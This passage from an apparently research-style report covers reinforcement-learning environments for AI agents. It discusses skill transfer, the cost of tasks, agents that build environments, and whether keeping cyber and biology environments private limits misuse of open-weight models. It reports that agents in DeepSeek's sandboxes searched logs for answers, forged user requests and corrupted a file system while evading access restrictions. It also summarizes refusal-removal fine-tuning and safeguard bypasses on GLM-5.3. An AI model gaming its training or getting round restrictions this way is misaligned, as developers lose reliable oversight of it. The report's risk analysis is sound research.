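Liu and colleagues link the damage to how much information an environment shows and how much planning its tasks need. They measure information by the length of the environment's text. An average state has 1,572 characters in ALFWorld and between 2,851 and 3,114 in the other three. They measure planning by the length of an attempt, which averaged 33.9 steps in WebShop, where the agent mostly looks through products until one matches, and 42 to 44 steps in the rest. Training in Sokoban and SciWorld did the least damage. Sokoban ranks highest on both measures, while SciWorld has long attempts but only a medium amount of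 information, slightly less than WebShop. Realism didn't explain the results, since training in Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, preserved more skill than training on ALFWorld's realistic housework.

The evidence for the information finding is stronger because the team tested it experimentally. They added irrelevant details, such as the color of a wall, to what the agent saw in about half of its training attempts. When the agent trained in WebShop, this raised its combined score in the other three environments by 33.4%, nearly to its level before training. The score rose by only 7.0% when the agent trained in ALFWorld and 5.7% when it trained in Sokoban.

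Nobody varied the amount of planning, so that finding rests on a comparison of four environments. The measure also counts every failed attempt as 50 steps, so a high value can mean either that a task needs a long plan or that agents often fail at it. Liu and colleagues call their evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) got a milder result in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, using two Qwen2.5 models and five environments. Training in one environment raised scores there by 15 to 79 points. The average change elsewhere ranged from −3.2 to +6.7 points and was positive in eight of ten runs. But training the larger model in BabyAI, a simple grid world, cut its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Training on a mixture of environments gave a better overall balance.

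### Does coding skill carry over?

Coding is the obvious domain to transfer skills from, since it has by far the most public tasks. The most encouraging evidence comes from Surge AI, which sells training data and environments. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a very large open-weight model, on 1,700 expert-written coding and terminal tasks. Its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 3, whose tasks extend to science, hardware and media, it solved nine of 74 tasks, up from one.

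Mehta and colleagues argue that the model learned to finish its work rather than learning new facts. Before training, its median failed attempt on one benchmark already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. On the newly solved tasks they examined, the trained model implemented the whole request and based its tests on the requirements instead of its own code. These habits should be useful outside software, but the study doesn't test that because all six benchmarks consist of coding or terminal work.

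In another Surge study, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction by training a Qwen3.5 model on 363 office tasks, none of them in software engineering. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, and the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that long tasks teach an agent to keep track of its goals and check its results.

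A simpler explanation may be that the model copied the working habits of Kimi K2.6, because it imitated 3,000 of that model's successful trajectories before reinforcement learning. The experiment can't separate the effects of imitation from those of reinforcement learning, and Surge ran it only once.

Results for reasoning tasks are less consistent. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that adding code to a mathematics training set improved coding but not everything else. Training on the same mathematics data also changed Qwen3's and Gemma-3's performance in opposite directions on many other tasks. Luo and colleagues attribute good transfer from mathematics, code and science to the large amount of this material in pretraining data. However, one founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other capabilities.

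Training is more likely to carry over between similar tasks. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes training small models in six negotiation environments. Training on haggling over Craigslist listings raised the score in another price-bargaining environment from 0.174 to 0.491, one of the two largest gains between environments.

Transfer is therefore most promising when the model already has the necessary knowledge but makes careless mistakes, or when a public environment requires similar actions. Practising on programming tasks might well help an agent that forgets to check its spreadsheets, but it probably won't help one that needs an exact medical code it has never learned.

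### Fine-tuning on recordings

Recorded trajectories are the better choice when people or stronger models can do the work but nobody can grade it reliably. They are also easier to use. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer fine-tuning, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up and adding examples to a fine-tuning set is easy. The recordings don't have to come from a working environment, as Cyber-Zero showed with simulated security trajectories.

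A model trained on a teacher's demonstrations usually sees only situations that the teacher got into. Xiaomi has a partial remedy, which it uses for work where rewards are hard to design, such as scientific research and long game-development projects. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi first trains a teacher model on demonstrations. The student model then receives a recorded history up to some point and writes the next turn itself, and the teacher scores each token. Since the student writes only one turn, no environment is needed to simulate what would happen next. But the student gets no practice at recovering from its own earlier mistakes, and its judgement can be only as good as the teacher's.

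Recordings can also protect a skill while the model trains on something else. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the initial fine-tuning data included WebShop but not Sokoban. Later training on Sokoban cut the WebShop success rate by only 11% in the fine-tuned model, compared with 56% in a model without the fine-tuning. But Sokoban skill became more fragile, as training on WebShop cut it by 36% in the fine-tuned model and raised it by 2% in the other. A developer who cares about a domain with no environment should therefore include recordings from it in the fine-tuning data before training elsewhere.

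### Having agents build the environment

DeepSeek considers it impractical to build environments by hand in the numbers it needs. In their September 2026 account of the company's sandbox system, Huang and colleagues describe how agents do it instead:

1. An agent works in an ordinary sandbox, following rules that keep the finished environment from slowing down the shared machines.
2. When the environment is ready, the agent takes a snapshot of the changes to the disk. The system can restore this snapshot as a new sandbox, so there is no separate packaging stage.
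3. The system removes leftover files that might contain reference answers. The agents that build environments and the agents that train in them also use separate accounts.
4. An internal platform, built by DeepSeek's researchers, checks the environment's quality and exports it in a standard format.

The precautions against leaks are necessary. Agents in DeepSeek's sandboxes searched system logs for answers and tried to forge user requests. After DeepSeek restricted access to files, one agent tried to get around this by swapping the contents of two files at a low level, which corrupted the file system and shut it down.

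This account shows that a leading lab relies on agents to build environments, but Huang and colleagues don't report how many environments the agents built, what share passed the checks, or how much models learned from them.

*MiMo-V2.6* describes in more detail how agents build environments for office work. One agent plans a workspace, others create its files and databases, and another checks that names, dates and totals agree. Agents then write tasks and grading rubrics. Models of different abilities attempt the tasks, and a reviewing agent looks for rubrics that reject good work or accept incomplete work. Xiaomi has made thousands of environments this way.

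Agents can install software, invent records, write tasks and look for leaks, but deciding what counts as a correct result is harder to delegate. Xiaomi uses agreement between several judge models to find ambiguous rubric items, but acknowledges that agreement alone doesn't show that a rubric captures the task. If all the judge models make the same mistake about tax law, for example, they will agree on the wrong answer.

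How much expert time it takes to define success depends on whether one decision can cover many tasks. In Xiaomi's flaw-reproduction tasks, a large program may have dozens of ways to crash, so rewarding any crash would often reward the wrong bug. Xiaomi therefore chose to compare the type of flaw and its location in the project's code with the original crash report, which a simple program can do for every task. In synthetic tool environments, a check of the final database can similarly define success across tasks. Openhagen Worlds could generate laboratory tasks because its simulator holds the hidden answer and much of the grading follows statistical rules.

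Legal advice has no equivalent rule for judging answers, so an expert may have to decide what a good answer contains for each case, and another expert may disagree. Generating an environment still saves work in such domains, but mostly on the parts that don't need an expert.

### Buying one

The best public evidence on prices comes from Barber and Denain's January 2026 interviews. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, but especially complex software tasks can, in rare cases, cost $20,000. Barber and Denain cite a figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis of about $20,000 for a simple copy of a website. One interviewee put a high-quality copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. Exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones.

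Newer reports give total spending rather than prices. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cited a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labeling firms. That total covers much more than environments, so it doesn't show whether the January prices have changed.

Buying makes the most sense when a domain needs many experts and the buyer has no experience managing them. One founder said that finding experts is fairly easy, but supervising them and checking their work is hard. The large data companies charge partly for that supervision.

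Buying an environment doesn't normally fill a gap in what's publicly available, because the seller wants to sell it again. Publishing it would end those sales, so a funder who wanted to do that would probably have to pay close to the price of exclusive rights.

### A budget for 1,000 tasks

Suppose a team buys 1,000 tasks that all run on one copied application. The low estimate uses the cheapest tasks and a simple website, and the high estimate uses $2,000 tasks and a complex product. Both assume the quoted prices are for non-exclusive sales.

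| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| One copied application | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| Total, non-exclusive | $220,000 | $2,300,000 |
| Total, exclusive (four times for low, five for high) | $880,000 | $11,500,000 |

The team also has to pay for training. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate this cost for Mechanize, a company that builds environments. They assume 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens:

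64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

If developers use each task in five training runs, the lifetime cost is $2,400 per task, or $2.4 million for all 1,000. Buying the tasks would then account for 8% of the combined cost at the low-end price and 49% at the high-end price.

Erdil and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to spend $2,400 on computing to train on a $100 task if a better, more expensive task would make that computing more productive. In August 2025 they predicted that labs would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Five months later, prices were mostly below that, though the forecast still had about seven months to run. Erdil and colleagues have an interest in this conclusion because their company sells expensive tasks.

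Xiaomi spent much less, with $2.6 million going to reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $0.9 million to the same for the smaller Flash model. The $2.4 million estimate for 1,000 tasks is nearly as much as Xiaomi spent on all of Pro's reinforcement learning, even though a single step of Xiaomi's training used 1,568 tasks.

*MiMo-V2.6* includes timelines of 30 training steps. If those steps account for the full cost, each run trained on about 47,000 groups of attempts (30 × 1,568), counting repeated tasks each time:

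| Cost | Mechanize's estimate | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One use of one task | $480 | About $55 | About $19 |
| 1,000 tasks, used once | $480,000 | About $55,000 | About $19,000 |
| 1,000 tasks, used five times | $2,400,000 | About $276,000 | About $96,000 |

The difference for Pro comes from fewer and shorter attempts, not cheaper tokens. Xiaomi made 16 attempts per task instead of 64, and each averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens rather than 500,000. Pro's total cost was between $23 and $32 per million training tokens, which is more than Mechanize assumed.

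At Xiaomi's costs, buying even the cheapest 1,000 tasks would cost about four times as much as using them once to train Pro. This makes the case for spending thousands of dollars per task much weaker, at least for attempts of this length. The case would be stronger if agents used millions of tokens per attempt.

Xiaomi's figures probably understate its total computing costs. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for less than half of research and development computing at all three companies it examined. A team's budget also has to cover any failed runs that come before a good one.

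### Are environments the main constraint?

Barber and Denain call creating environments and tasks a key bottleneck, because extra compute is largely wasted without good tasks to use it on. One founder said the only thing limiting the company's revenue was the difficulty of making enough tasks of the required quality. This is good evidence of strong demand, although the founder sells environments.

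Spending comparisons don't show which input is holding back progress, since a cheap input can still be the scarce one. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the year from September 2025. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's research and development computing for 2025 at $4.1 billion, about four times as much. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, ddkang estimates that data labeling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. The two comparisons are compatible because ddkang counts only the marginal cost of training released models, while Epoch AI's figure includes experiments.

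Training in software is often limited by computing power. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open training project that used only about 4,000 public coding and terminal tasks, although far more were available. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 65.6% to 67.8%. Each reward required starting a sandbox, making dozens to hundreds of tool calls and running tests. The team didn't have the computing power to use more tasks, so another 100,000 of the same kind would have done little to help.

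More training compute may not help much either. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that scaling up reinforcement learning gives poor returns. Ord estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more compute when a model answers takes about 10,000 times more training compute. Epoch AI replies that the data behind this are thin. Xiaomi's results are more encouraging. Pro's score on the software benchmark DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6 as training spending increased.

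Base-model ability can matter more than either. Llama-3.1-8B still scored near zero in SciWorld, a complete, working environment, after extensive reinforcement learning, and learned only after seeing demonstrations. For stronger models, better tasks can help. The generated terminal tasks in TMax barely improved a strong 27-billion-parameter model, while Surge's expert-written tasks raised Kimi K2.7 Code from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The models and training methods differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits Mechanize's view that stronger models need better tasks.

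For most professional work, I think the shortage of expert graders limits training more than the lack of environments. Agents can already produce a plausible simulated law firm with clients and emails, but it is of little use if nobody can judge which advice was good. Developers who rely on transfer or recordings instead still need graded tasks to find out whether the model has improved.

A small test set is therefore a sensible first purchase. Fifty expert-graded tasks would cost $10,000 to $100,000 at January's prices. If the model's score on them rises after training on public coding tasks, the missing environment matters less than it seemed. If the model never succeeds, it needs demonstrations or a stronger base model before a larger environment would help. The case for building or buying a larger environment is strongest when the model sometimes succeeds but doesn't improve with training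 elsewhere.

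## Whether withholding environments limits misuse of open-weight models

A shortage of public environments could have a benefit in offensive cyber operations and parts of biology, if it stops people from training open-weight models to do harm. The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further.
2. Turning a general model into a dangerous specialist takes a suitable environment.
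3. Few such environments are public.
4. Keeping them scarce therefore limits who can make a dangerous specialist.

The first step holds. *GLM-5.3*, the download page for a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. Z.ai cannot recall any of them. Whether the other steps hold depends on the domain and the attacker.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

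Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

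The researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained it further to improve its skill in each domain. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, for biology, with three open-weight models from other developers.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
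|---|---|---|
| Training | Question sets, with a web browser | 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, with a terminal and a browser |
| Effect | Substantial gains on many tests | A slight gain on professional-level puzzles, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one internal test, worse on the others, similar on outside tests | No better on any test |
| Main weakness | Below experts at finding faults in protocols | No successes on five simulated networks without hints |

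Most of the biology gain came from the model using a browser and no longer refusing requests. Neither change helped in cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused and the trained one seldom used its browser. Other methods, including fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, added at most four points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged the trained model below "High" capability in both domains. In biology, "High" means that a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

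These researchers could build their own environments and had one of the best training systems in the world, but they got almost no improvement in cyber skill. A lack of environments was therefore not the main obstacle for this model. Many of the failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. Surge AI's experiments suggest that ordinary coding tasks, which are plentiful, can improve habits like these.

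The study is weaker evidence about what better environments could do, because its training puzzles were few and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Wallace and colleagues also didn't give the rival open-weight models the same training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models.

### Later models and later tests

Much stronger open-weight models have appeared since. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning.

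| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, reproducing known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench, developing attacks on known flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai deliberately had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai calls the model's cyber ability "emergent" on its model page and says it "developed faster than we expected" as post-training grew. Both accounts may be partly true. By Axios' account, a capable developer made up for the shortage of public environments by using its own. If general training supplied much of the skill, as Z.ai's account suggests, withholding cyber environments would have made less difference.

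GLM-5.3's release also weakens the second step of the argument, because an attacker can now download a capable model instead of training one. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. However, the security firm Irregular found that the model completed only three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model. Public training environments are also scarcest for long operations, so scarcity could still matter there.

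Government tests suggest that any delay may be short, because an attacker who can't find an environment may only have to wait for the next open-weight model. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), matched GLM-5.2 with a closed model released four months earlier.

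Few developers have repeated OpenAI's experiment. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) names gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to its authors with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. At least one other developer has partly repeated the experiment. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst-case capabilities of its Inkling models. For the larger model, the lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions versions with refusals suppressed and concludes that the model added no material risk beyond existing open-weight models. Suppressing refusals is a good test of what someone could do by removing the safeguards, but not of what a group could achieve by training the model in new skills.

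### A lone actor, a funded group and a state

| Attacker | Can do without a new environment | What scarcity may still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | Download a capable model, remove its refusals, train a small model on public puzzles | Little, because computing power and skill run out first |
| Funded group | All of that, plus substantial further training | Quick, cheap training for long operations on defended networks |
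| State | Build environments and, in some cases, models | Very little |

A lone actor gains most from a finished model, because almost no individual can afford to run reinforcement learning on a model the size of GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters. Normann and colleagues showed that small models are affordable to train, but theirs struggled with an unfamiliar kind of weakness.

Withholding environments is most likely to hinder a funded group. A group with the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed could pay for the training, but it would also need realistic networks, competent defenders and graders that resist cheating. A free collection of these might save it months of expert work. Withholding simpler environments offers much less protection. For CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues built a pipeline that prepares a puzzle's container in half a second on average, a job that can take a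 practitioner an hour. They started from a public teaching archive that anyone else could use.

States can hire the experts and build the networks for their own cyber ranges, and military clients already use private ones. Withholding a public range may inconvenience a state somewhat.

Biology is different because a downloaded environment can't supply a laboratory or hands-on practice in one. Hazardous data may matter more than environments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which removing biohazard text from a model's original training data made the model over ten times more resistant than other methods did to learning the material later. However, AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that this protection doesn't necessarily survive fine-tuning in models of proteins. Someone with the removed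 data may be able to restore the knowledge without an interactive environment.

### The case for publishing

Releasing an environment carries different risks from releasing model weights, although most of the debate is about weights and people often apply the same arguments to environments. An environment doesn't make a model more capable until someone pays to train the model in it, and people can also use it to test whether a model is dangerous.

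Public environments also help defenders. Wang and colleagues found 34 previously unknown flaws and 18 incomplete fixes while testing agents on CyberGym. Z.ai makes the same argument for open weights and says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after leading US models refused to help.

Publication also lets outsiders check the work. Thinking Machines Lab argues that researchers learned how easily refusals can be removed only because they could study open weights directly. Independent audits of environments have been just as useful, and many of the faulty graders described earlier were found because the tasks were public. Researchers need the same access to replicate a study. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its worst-case study exactly, because the company did not release the trained models and described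 its method only in general terms.

### The case for restraint

Fasano and colleagues give Anthropic's reasons for restricting Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that could build complete attacks. Selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had anything similar. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but accept that defenders benefit too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but the restriction also lost Anthropic potential customers.

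*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that open weights have "no undo button" and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Releasing an environment is also irreversible once people have copied it.

The two sides disagree most about whether attackers or defenders gain more. Nathan Lambert, a prominent defender of open models, had written that more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, there was little public evidence of much change. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier view but admits to being nervous about it. Lambert's best argument is that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a Firefox user's computer, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit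 it. This argument is less reassuring for environments that cover whole attacks, because they would train an agent to connect the stages.

### Four middle courses

| Policy | Benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish tasks without solutions | Gives attackers no demonstrations to copy | Reinforcement learning needs only the grader |
| Use only old, patched flaws | Reveals no new way into updated software | The skill carries over to unknown flaws |
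| Vet users | Keeps out casual misuse | One approved user can leak a copy |
| Publish results only | Prevents direct reuse | Outsiders can't check or repeat the work |

Withholding solutions works best against weak models. It could keep a model that never succeeds from starting to learn, but a model that sometimes succeeds can produce its own solutions. Zhuo and colleagues found public write-ups for 23% of CTF-Dojo's puzzles, and giving them to models as hints raised success rates by up to 64% in relative terms. Withholding solutions doesn't help if someone has already posted them, as often happens with competition puzzles.

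Using patched flaws is a sensible minimum because the solution to a task then can't be used to attack up-to-date software, although many organizations are slow to install updates. CyberGym's tasks concern known flaws, so the 34 new ones discovered through it show that much of the skill is general.

Developers can vet users temporarily or permanently. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their most cyber-capable models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a model that customers could use and fine-tune on the company's service. The company planned to release the weights the following week, after outside safety tests. A week or two is enough to catch a serious problem, but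 it gives defenders little time to repair software.

A hosted environment would be a stronger form of vetting. Researchers would submit an agent and receive a score, while the tasks and grader stayed on the host's computers. The host could monitor use and withdraw access, as Thinking Machines Lab can with hosted fine-tuning. The host would also have to limit attempts, because anyone who collects enough scores can train on them.

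Publishing environments openly seems reasonable for puzzles and patched flaws, where public material already exists. Hosting them under access rules makes more sense for environments with realistic, defended networks, which are still scarce enough for those rules to have some effect.

### What creators and hubs do now

Creators of cyber environments differ in what they release. CTF-Dojo, Xiaomi's flaw-reproduction tasks, and the practice machines from Normann and colleagues are public. Jiang and colleagues release RangeFactory's most sensitive material only for controlled research use, and CYBER RANGES keeps its scenarios private.

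In biology, Aviary's code is public, while Openhagen licenses its laboratory tasks to partners, seemingly more for commercial reasons than for safety.

The hubs appear to leave it largely to contributors to decide whether to publish hazardous environments. The introductory page for Prime Intellect's Environments Hub doesn't mention screening for them, though the company may have rules elsewhere. Screening by a hub could stop a hazardous environment from spreading widely, but its creator could still publish it on an ordinary code-hosting site.

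### Where the evidence is too thin

None of these studies measures how much a public environment helps an attacker. Measuring that would take at least two training runs with the same open-weight model and computing budget. One run would use only what is already public, and the other would add the environment being studied. Testers would then compare the two models on networks that neither had seen. A third run, on coding tasks alone, would show how much of the danger comes from general skill.

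Without such a comparison, nobody can say how much of GLM-5.3's improvement came from cyber practice. The government tests don't show this either, because they measured models in roughly the form their developers released. The one detailed study of training for harm used a model that is now well behind the best open-weight ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends making adversarial fine-tuning tests a necessary step before release. These tests would gradually produce better evidence if developers published the results.

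It is also unclear whether environments can favour defenders. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for work on questions such as whether fine-tuning can improve defensive skills while barely improving offensive ones. If it can, publishing environments for detecting and repairing flaws would be much less risky. One reason for doubt is that RangeFactory reuses software from CVE-Factory's repair tasks.
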